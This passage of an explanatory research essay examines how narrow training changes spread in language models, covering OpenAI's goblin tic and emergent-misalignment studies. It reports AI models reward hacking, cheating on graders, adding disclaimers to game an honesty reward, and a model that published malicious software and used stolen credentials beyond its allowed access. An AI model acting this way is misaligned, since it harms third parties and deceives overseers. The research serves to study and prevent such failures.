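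With GPT-5.4 the company saw a bigger rise and investigated again. This time it found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The system prompt for Nerdy asked the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Allowing for the difference in volume, goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in all others:

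$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The prompt could explain some of this, because it includes an instruction to be whimsical. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses containing those words.

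The comparison is between responses to the same task, so a preference for tasks where goblins belong cannot explain the higher scores. But it does not show that the word itself earned the extra points. Responses with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, which a reward for playfulness would favour. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which responses with goblins scored higher, so it does not measure how much higher they scored.

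OpenAI then had to explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, because it had applied this reward only to responses written under that prompt. When staff tracked the words during training, they found that mentions without the prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This was a cross-domain shift, from Nerdy conversations to all the others.

The same relative increase can produce very different absolute increases. If goblin mentions doubled in both settings, from 78 to 156 per 1,000 Nerdy responses and from 1 to 2 per 1,000 others, a user without the Nerdy prompt would hardly notice. But ChatGPT writes 39 times as many responses without that prompt, so across a million responses the doubling would add 1,950 mentions under Nerdy and 975 elsewhere. A third of the extra mentions would appear in conversations where nobody had asked for a nerdy style and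 no reward had encouraged one.

### How reused outputs kept the habit going

When developers remove a reward, the responses it has already influenced remain. Developers often use models' responses as training examples, and OpenAI describes how this can reinforce a verbal tic through a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in the responses it writes during training. Developers use some of those responses for fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to use the word again. The fine-tuning examples need not contain any trace of the Nerdy prompt.

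Reuse alone would only preserve a tic at its existing level. For it to grow, something must favour the responses that contain it. Let $p$ be the share of responses with a goblin, and suppose the selection process is $k$ times as likely to keep one of these as to keep any other response. The share in the new training data is then

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}$$

If $k = 1$, the share stays the same. If $k = 1.5$ and each new model reproduces the frequencies in its data, a tic grows from 1.0 per 1,000 responses to 1.5, 2.2 and 3.4 over three rounds. Real training is messier. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came through reused outputs and how much came directly from reinforcement learning.

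In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

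GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the idea that the habit passed through the data, although the two models also differ in other ways.

Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so in this case people found the problem before release. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids mentioning goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It doesn't change the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want to keep the goblin references.

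### Harm and visibility

OpenAI withdrew the harmful change in days and the harmless one only after months, but harm had little to do with how quickly each was detected. Users could recognise absurd flattery in a single answer, whereas a single mention of a goblin looked like a stylistic choice, and the pattern was visible only across many conversations. A harmful behaviour could be just as hard to spot. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice in one answer out of a thousand, few users would be able to notice.

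Answers that wrongly validate a user's doubts would also be harder to count, because no search term finds them all, whereas a simple search finds every use of a suspected word. Even so, the goblins came to light only because people had noticed them and asked for a check. OpenAI says no failing evaluation or unusual training metric had pointed to the problem.

The goblin account gives stronger evidence of cause than the GPT-4o account, because it compares responses to the same tasks and tracks the words through training. Still, neither is a controlled experiment. OpenAI did not report training a second model identical except for the Nerdy reward, and it acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. It also chose which results to publish, and outsiders cannot check them against the underlying data. Two published cases are also not enough to estimate how often updates have side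 effects, since companies are unlikely to write about changes they never noticed or could not explain.

### Two comparable cases at Anthropic

During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a behaviour also spread beyond the tasks that had taught it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer. In February 2026, staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model from before it had learned these habits, and changed the tasks. The company could undo the change before release because it was already looking for reward hacking during training.

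Anthropic had less success with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model. The training for one included a few tasks to teach it to respect boundaries. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes the job impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. It left them out of the other version's training and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions.

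The version without the boundary tasks did slightly worse on alignment evaluations. Anthropic judged the drop within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable, so the company chose it for release. Like OpenAI with GPT-4o, Anthropic gave more weight to a favourable impression of usefulness than to a faint warning, though here the warning came from the evaluations and the favourable impression from staff.

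Anthropic later discovered that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly in a cybersecurity exercise. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a real company's database. In a simulation built afterwards to resemble such incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

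Anthropic now says that leaving out the boundary tasks was a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment, but it found no definitive root cause. It also ran a kind of comparison that neither OpenAI account includes. It trained a new branch with more of these tasks, starting from a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning. It then scored the new branch and the released model for biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target is real, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The new branch averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Because the new branch trained on a broader set of tasks than the one Anthropic had dropped, the result is better evidence that such training helps than of how much harm the original omission did.

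## Why does a narrow change spread?

Most of what researchers know about why narrow changes spread comes from experiments in which they control the training data and can look inside the model. These experiments are much smaller than a product update. They have produced four ideas, several of which could be true together. Training may strengthen an internal feature that many kinds of bad behaviour share. It may favour general habits because they are easier to learn than narrow ones. It may change which character the model plays. And a behaviour may spread further when the training conversations resemble the model's ordinary way of answering.

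### A feature that many kinds of bad behaviour share

Single activations are hard to interpret, because each number helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a token's activations $a$ as a sum of fixed directions:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength on that token. There may be millions of features, but only a few dozen can be active at once, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Many features track something a person can recognise. Researchers infer what each feature means from the texts that activate it most strongly, rather than choosing its meaning in advance.

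Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment. For example, the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

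To see what had changed, the team ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each feature, as with a persona vector, and checked whether it then gave misaligned answers. Several of the ten strongest features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a wartime pilot laughing about firing on a crowd, and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules.

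Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned. When asked for one wish, it answered with unlimited control over the lives of all people. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening the feature removed almost all the misalignment from the insecure-code model but less from the model trained on bad legal advice, so something else must contribute to the legal model's misalignment.

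Steering shows that a feature can change behaviour, but it doesn't explain why training would strengthen that feature. Wang and colleagues therefore turned up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, with no other change, and measured how probable the training answers became. The answers became more probable in every set of wrong advice and less probable in almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the feature therefore helps the model fit wrong advice during fine-tuning, and the feature then affects answers on other subjects too.

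A second experiment suggests that the bad persona exists before fine-tuning. The team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. Rewards carry far less information than thousands of written examples, yet this model also became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or named other characters users use to get around a chatbot's rules.

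### How much bad data, and how easily does the effect reverse?

Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data the effect requires by varying the share of bad examples in a dataset fixed at 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it appeared at 75%, and was mild even then. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. The researchers warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, since earlier work on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

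The effect also seemed easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining it on a similar number of correct answers about health, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment had faded faster than the narrow habit that caused it.

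Later work gives reasons to distrust such quick recoveries. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples undid the damage, but then traced most of this effect to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes other research in which harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts resembling the original training data.

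### More features, and doubts about their role

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies the feature whose activity fell most, which is most active at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making their answers incoherent. Many of the weakened features seem to work only as protection, because suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misaligned.

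Flattery and misalignment may share some internal features. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for features that influence two behaviours: general misalignment after training on wrong health information, and excessive validation of users' beliefs. The same feature had the strongest effect on both. They called it "provocative" because it responds to heated political writing and produces over-the-top language. The two behaviours look very different, so this overlap would have been hard to guess from the training data.

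The basic finding holds beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never produced misaligned answers.

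Their results also show that it is easy to pick the wrong feature. Only a fifth of the candidate features they selected by apparent meaning could cause misalignment, and how much a feature's activity rose did not predict how well it could steer the model. A large change inside a model may therefore be unrelated to the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. This suggests that activating a feature is not enough to make training strengthen it.

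Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained GPT-4o on mistakes made by people. The human-written training data included vulnerable code from real projects and wrong answers to mathematics questions. After they excluded the runs that made the model incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Either human mistakes lack something that synthetic ones have, or the shared feature is only part of the explanation.

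### Why training would prefer a general habit

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice converge on a single direction in their activations, which researchers can use to control the misaligned behaviour. This convergence suggests that something makes that direction easy for training to reach.

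The overlap may extend to the parts of the model that do the computing. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and ranked the heads by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. These rates come from nine prompts and one model family, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

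Training examples of bad medical advice are consistent with two lessons, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice". To compare the two, Soligo and Turner needed a way to teach only the first, as they describe in a research update, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other fields did not isolate the medical lesson. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and when the data was diluted enough to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

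They succeeded by penalising any change outside medicine. In outline, training minimised

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{medical}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0, p_\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is low when the model $p_\theta$ gives a high probability to the bad answer $y$ to a medical question $x$. The second term uses the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, to measure how far the model's probabilities are from those of its original version $p_0$ on questions from other fields. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

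A model can learn the narrow habit, but it is a worse solution than the general one. Both versions had only the bad medical answers to imitate, yet the general version fitted them better and with a smaller change to the parameters. The narrow version also deteriorated faster when the researchers added random noise to both. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow version turned into the general one.

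A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose fine-tuning can change only two numbers, both starting at zero. Raising $g$ makes bad answers more likely everywhere. Raising $n$ does so only in proportion to an internal signal $m$, which is 0.5 on medical questions and 0 on all others. Write the log-odds of a bad answer as

$$z = -5 + g + mn$$

At first $z$ is −5 on every question, which means a bad answer 0.7% of the time. Gradient descent, the method used in all this training, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the loss. On medical examples, a small increase in $g$ raises $z$ twice as much as the same increase in $n$, so $g$ grows twice as fast. When training has raised the medical $z$ to 1, which means 73% bad answers, $g = 4.8$ and $n = 2.4$. On non-medical questions $z$ is then −0.2, which means 45% bad answers, although the training data contained no such questions.

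If a penalty holds $g$ at zero, $n$ must rise to 12 to reach the same medical score, which is a much larger change. If the penalty is then removed, further training again raises $g$ faster than $n$. These results depend on the assumed strength of the medical signal, $m$. If $m$ were 2 instead of 0.5, $n$ would contribute most of the medical score, and only 2% of non-medical answers would be bad. Gradient descent favours whichever route already has the stronger effect on the answers, and in these experiments that seems to be the general route.

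The toy model does not explain why the general version also reached a lower loss. In the discussion under the update, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow version's loss rises sharply whenever it fails to recognise a medical question. For example, a general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 0.11. A narrow model that gives it 0.95 on 95% of the questions and 0.01 on the other 5% would have a slightly higher average probability, but its average loss would be 0.28 because the logarithmic loss is very large on the rare misses. Another participant objected that language models are very good at identifying medical questions. The update did not measure how often such misses occur.

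A better training schedule might find a narrow solution that is just as good. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that matched the usual training loss while staying better aligned elsewhere. This makes an easily reached narrow solution less likely but does not rule one out.

In the penalty experiment, some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but misaligned answers appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned change. Training had still produced the general direction, but it was just too weak to show in the models' answers.

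It remains unclear why a general direction for bad behaviour is so effective. Soligo and colleagues report that it has more influence than the narrow direction on pretraining text, which suggests that the model's preference for it begins in pretraining. A model may need a concept that covers liars, villains and cynics to predict what they say, whereas very little text comes from people who are malicious only about medicine.

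### Choosing a character

The persona selection model, in which a model learns characters during pretraining, offers one explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Training then makes the assistant more like that character, including in ways the example never showed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model portrays the assistant as 98% a conscientious programmer, 1% a careless one and 1% a malicious one. Asked for ordinary code, these three add a hidden vulnerability 1%, 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. By Bayes' rule, one vulnerable answer raises the malicious programmer's share from 1% to 28%, and a second raises it to 71%. The malicious programmer is also the most likely of the three to recommend a hitman. If the user had asked for vulnerable code, all three would have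 supplied it, and the shares would have stayed the same. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning performs this calculation, but it reproduces Betley and colleagues' result with openly requested insecure code.

The same reasoning applies to the old bird names, since someone who uses them probably lives in the 19th century. It may also apply to warmth. People comforting a sad friend often let a mistake pass, and the warm models' accuracy fell most when the user expressed sadness.

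The evidence for persona selection includes an experiment in which the model saw no demonstrations of the behaviour. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data and got a worse-behaved assistant after post-training. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems produced a better-behaved one. Because the researchers changed the available characters and the assistant changed with them, this study is stronger evidence than finding a character that fits a behaviour already observed.

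Researchers are always tempted, though, to pick a character that fits after they have seen the result. If training on insecure code had made the model timid, someone could have explained it by saying the model was acting like a nervous programmer. The account makes firm predictions only if researchers say beforehand which characters an example implies, and how strongly.

Marks and colleagues also warn that the internal evidence may be skewed, because researchers may find it easier to interpret features that a model has kept from pretraining than features that post-training created. If so, they would mostly see the pretraining features, which support persona selection, and could miss the others.

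### Distance from the default assistant

Persona selection does little to predict how far a new trait will spread. A model might show it in every conversation or only when a prompt resembles the training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that models have a default persona, which answers when there are no special instructions, and that it influences the personas that particular prompts call up. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts. Training under a more distant prompt mostly changes the persona which that prompt calls up, so the behaviour stays confined to it.

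To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising users' mathematics whether or not it is right, and cheating on coding tests. They taught each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to ones that cast the model as an amnesiac or an artificial creature made by alchemy. They defined the narrowness of a behaviour as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. For example, a model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and an average of 10% under the others has a narrowness of 50 points.

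Before any fine-tuning, the team also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default position. The further a prompt moved them, the narrower the behaviour tended to be after fine-tuning. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen (about half of the variation) and 0.59 for Llama (about a third).

A correlation could have some other cause, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. They used a prompt for a nerdy, playful mentor, much like ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, and trained Qwen to respond to 8,000 ordinary web texts the same way with that prompt as with no prompt. This reduced the prompt's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they taught the model to cheat under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, so the cheating spread fully to other prompts. For goblins, narrowness fell only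 from 61.9 to 51.3.

Earlier training can also accidentally make a later change spread. After the team had trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, sycophancy taught under other prompts spread more widely, and its average narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. If a company trains an assistant in many stages, a habit taught under one personality could therefore spread beyond it, even if the same habit would have stayed within that personality in a fresh model. This might have happened with ChatGPT's goblins, though OpenAI's account includes no test of it.

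Zhao and colleagues also used the idea to stop behaviours from spreading. Their "persona-preserving regularisation" adds a penalty to the ordinary task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid \text{default}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{default}, x)\big)\big]$$

The task loss teaches the behaviour under the training prompt. The penalty compares the new and original models' answers to the same questions $x$ without a system prompt, and grows as the answers diverge. It protects the default persona, whereas Soligo and colleagues' penalty protected other subjects. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under a prompt calling it "a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% and left the habit intact under the training prompt. The penalty did not include most of those other prompts, so protecting the default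 persona also reduced the spread to them, as the theory predicts.

For reinforcement learning they used a version of the penalty that reverses the comparison. Qwen practised on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution that replaced the test with one that always passes. The results under the training prompt, and under one that forbids cheating, were:

| Training | Correct solutions, training prompt | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, prompt forbidding it |
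|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| With a standard KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The standard penalty, which applies under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but lost more of the gain in correct solutions. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the difference in accuracy between the two penalties is less certain than the fall in cheating.

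Zhao and colleagues caution that the distance measure can rank training prompts by how widely a behaviour is likely to spread from them, but does not give a calibrated estimate of how far it will spread. The correlation between distance and spread also varies between behaviours. They tested only fixed system prompts. In real use, the context may come from a long conversation, a document or the way a user frames a request, and nobody knows whether the correlation holds in those cases.

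Their theory also concerns spread between prompts, which differs from spread between subjects. In another experiment, they trained Llama on risky financial advice, each time with a trigger in the system prompt, such as a random code, and then asked it general questions unrelated to finance. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 57% to 67% of the time with the trigger and 28% to 49% without it. The penalty reduced the rate without the trigger to between 2% and 5%, but the rate with the trigger stayed high, at 60% to 69%. Misalignment therefore still spread from finance to other subjects, but mostly when the trigger was present.

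### Where the explanations disagree

The four ideas are mostly compatible. For example, a shared feature could be the internal form of a character, and gradient descent could favour that character because strengthening one feature is easier than learning a new rule. All four are consistent with the spread of good conduct from OpenAI's health conversations as well as with the spread of bad conduct. Their predictions differ in a few places.

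Vetter and colleagues' villain stories test the shared-feature explanation against persona selection. If activating the harmful feature during training were enough, the stories should have caused misalignment, but they did not. Persona selection does not predict that they would, because a story about a villain, unlike a harmful answer in the assistant's own voice, is not evidence that the assistant is a villain. The result therefore favours persona selection, although the synthetic answers were also phrased differently from the stories, which could have mattered instead.

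The results for vulnerable code from real projects are evidence against the simplest version of persona selection, which predicts that this code should imply a character similar to the one implied by Betley and colleagues' synthetic code, since both appeared as the assistant's answer. Perhaps accidental flaws look careless instead of malicious. Testing that would require rating how deliberate the flaws in each dataset look and checking whether the ratings predict the misalignment.

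The accounts also explain the effect of permission differently. Under persona selection, a bad behaviour that the training prompt allows is weaker evidence about the assistant's character, so it should spread less. The preference for general habits could explain the same result, because a model asked for vulnerable code is already likely to write it, so training has less to change. When Zhao and colleagues told Qwen during training that it could exploit the grader, it still cheated 39.1% of the time under a prompt that forbade cheating. The rate was 53.6% without permission, but results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. Permission did not contain the behaviour in the way persona selection would suggest.

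*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises such explanations for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It asks instead whether the model already treats the training data and the test questions as similar before fine-tuning. If so, the spread might be less surprising. Domingues and colleagues point out that the existing explanations come from different models, datasets and training set-ups, so nobody can test them against one another.

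None of the explanations yet accounts for the differences between models. The same thirteen datasets shifted Ministral-3-14B far more than Gemma-4-31B. Both learned from large amounts of human text, which should have included plenty of villains. Gemma's harmful features may be weaker, its narrow solutions easier to find, or its default persona harder to change, but no published measurement shows which.

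## Why can the outcome not be read off the training data?

The same thirteen datasets shifted some models strongly and others hardly at all, so the outcome must depend on more than the data. This is inconvenient for developers, because reading the training data is an easy check they can do before training. It would be enough only if the examples determined how the trained model behaves on inputs unlike them. Experiments have found several ways this fails, including some where the data contain nothing a reader would object to.

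### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose an assistant receives 20 kinds of request and handles each kind either well or badly. A training set about one kind can determine its behaviour on that kind. The other 19 allow $2^{19}$, or 524,288, combinations of good and bad behaviour, and every one fits the examples perfectly. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. Factors besides the data, such as the model's starting parameters or gradient descent's tendency to make small changes, must determine which combination results.

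In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built an example small enough that the competing rules can be written down. They taught a simple network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it further on two groups of images. The first contained the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner, all labelled 7. The second contained 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch and with their correct labels. Two rules fit every training image. Either the patch always means 7, or only the low digits change. The training set therefore leaves open what the network should do with a patched 5.

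After training with 500 patched digits, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Repeating the training with 9,000 extra images of 0 to 4, unpatched and correctly labelled, raised the figure to 60.5%, even though both rules fit the extra images too. Both networks classified almost all patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, so a test on the kind of image that was mislabelled would not have distinguished them.

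The dataset of old bird names contains 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. A model trained on it could also learn more than one thing. It could learn to answer questions about birds from an old book, or to write as if it were 1838. GPT-4.1 learned the second. Clarke and colleagues recount that Betley's team found open models showed this behavior much less, even though the training examples were the same.

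People choose between such rules by guessing what the developer wanted. Gradient descent cannot make that guess, and it leads to whichever solution is easiest to reach from the model's current parameters.

### Two models that behave alike can respond differently

Those parameters depend on all of the model's earlier training, which may have left differences that do not show in anything the model writes. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such hidden differences in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters with two traits each. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and talks people out of their human friendships. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

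For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents in the style of encyclopedia entries, news articles, novels and other common formats. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, to predict the mixture token by token, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait, such as explaining science like a duck. Finally, they asked the models ten questions designed to bring out the second trait, ten times each.

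Models trained on the documents alone showed the second trait in 0% of answers. Models fine-tuned on the first trait without the documents did not show it either. Models that went through both stages showed it in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. A model fine-tuned only to talk like a duck urged users to let their friendships drift away, and one fine-tuned only to express an interest in quantum mechanics gave subjugating humanity as its goal.

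A developer could therefore start with two models that both score 0% on a test of how often they discourage friendships, fine-tune both on the same 1,000 harmless answers, and get one safe model and one harmful one. Even a careful reading of those answers would not reveal the difference.

To test whether any further fine-tuning would bring out the second trait, the team took Qwen models already trained on the documents and fine-tuned them on similar but different traits, such as a love of eagles or an interest in chemistry. The second trait then appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the trait from the documents. The documents may have contributed to this selectivity, because the instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents included the claim that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ordinary text rarely states such links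 explicitly, so the experiment shows that strong couplings are possible but not that pretraining often creates them.

A sufficiently patient auditor could have found the link in the earlier documents. Hahm and colleagues made this harder by adding 1,000 documents that paired each character's second trait with a third. In Ducky's new documents, an entity that wants a user to itself recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. A language model checked all but one of the 8,098 documents in the three combined sets and found none that described the first and third traits together. The researchers read the remaining document themselves. Yet fine-tuning on the first trait also brought out the third, in 100% of answers for Acaciawl, 71% for Quanquer and 64% for Ducky.

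An auditor looking for such effects would need to follow chains across documents. A thousand traits form 499,500 pairs but about 498.5 million chains of three. Even knowing that two traits are linked does not always let the auditor predict the outcome. When the team fine-tuned on the second trait instead, the first appeared in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer but in none for Ducky.

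A model's history does not always matter this much. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) reports that four models pretrained on different descriptions of AI systems initially behaved differently, but all became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three narrow harmful datasets. In that experiment, the fine-tuning data were a good guide to whether misalignment would appear, and the pretraining text made little difference.

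### Harmless data can activate other data

Checking datasets one at a time works only if each has the same effect in a mixture as it has alone. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt this, because changes that looked beneficial separately may have combined badly. Clarke and colleagues found a more extreme interaction, in which examples that do almost nothing alone have a strong effect when mixed with harmless ones. They named it homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

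In one experiment, researchers put the name "Michael" before each request that was answered with an old bird name. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with current bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, reached 77.3%. Longer training doesn't explain the rise, because Gemma's rate was 7.7% with the same total number of examples and training steps but only 100 old names. The LLM judge was lenient, which may have inflated all the rates, but that alone would not make the answers to Michael differ so much from the answers to everyone else.

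The same thing can happen with misbehaviour. Developers sometimes train on examples of reward hacking under an "inoculation prompt", a system prompt that openly asks for the hack, in the hope that the model will not cheat without it. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 such examples. Under the same prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with the model's own honest answers under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, although only 194 examples of cheating remained. The rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5%. The 6.7% and 15.7% figures are the highest rates each run reached during training, averaged over three runs.

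A small regression shows how dilution can have this effect. Describe each training example by two features, one for the task (a request for a bird name) and one for the trigger (the name Michael). Give the task feature a value of 3 and the trigger a value of 1, since a name is a small part of a prompt. The strength of the trait in an answer is then

$$y = 3w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}$$

For the old-name examples the target is $y = 1$. Many pairs of weights achieve this, including $(1/3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If training tends to produce small changes, it will reach the pair with the smallest sum of squares, $(0.3, 0.1)$. In a later conversation that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with birds, the task feature is 0 and the trigger feature is 1, so $y$ is only 0.1. The model has learned to show the trait mostly when asked for bird names.

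If we add one clean example, a request for a bird name without Michael and with a target of 0, then $3w_{\text{task}} = 0$, and the only exact fit to both examples is $(0, 1)$. This raises $y$ in the later conversation to 1, ten times its previous value. The clean example contains neither the trait nor the trigger, but it rules out the task as the source of the trait, which leaves only the name.

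This is a limiting case of Clarke and colleagues' own model, a ridge regression, which fits the targets while penalising large weights. My two-example version is what remains as that penalty shrinks to zero. With the penalty, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

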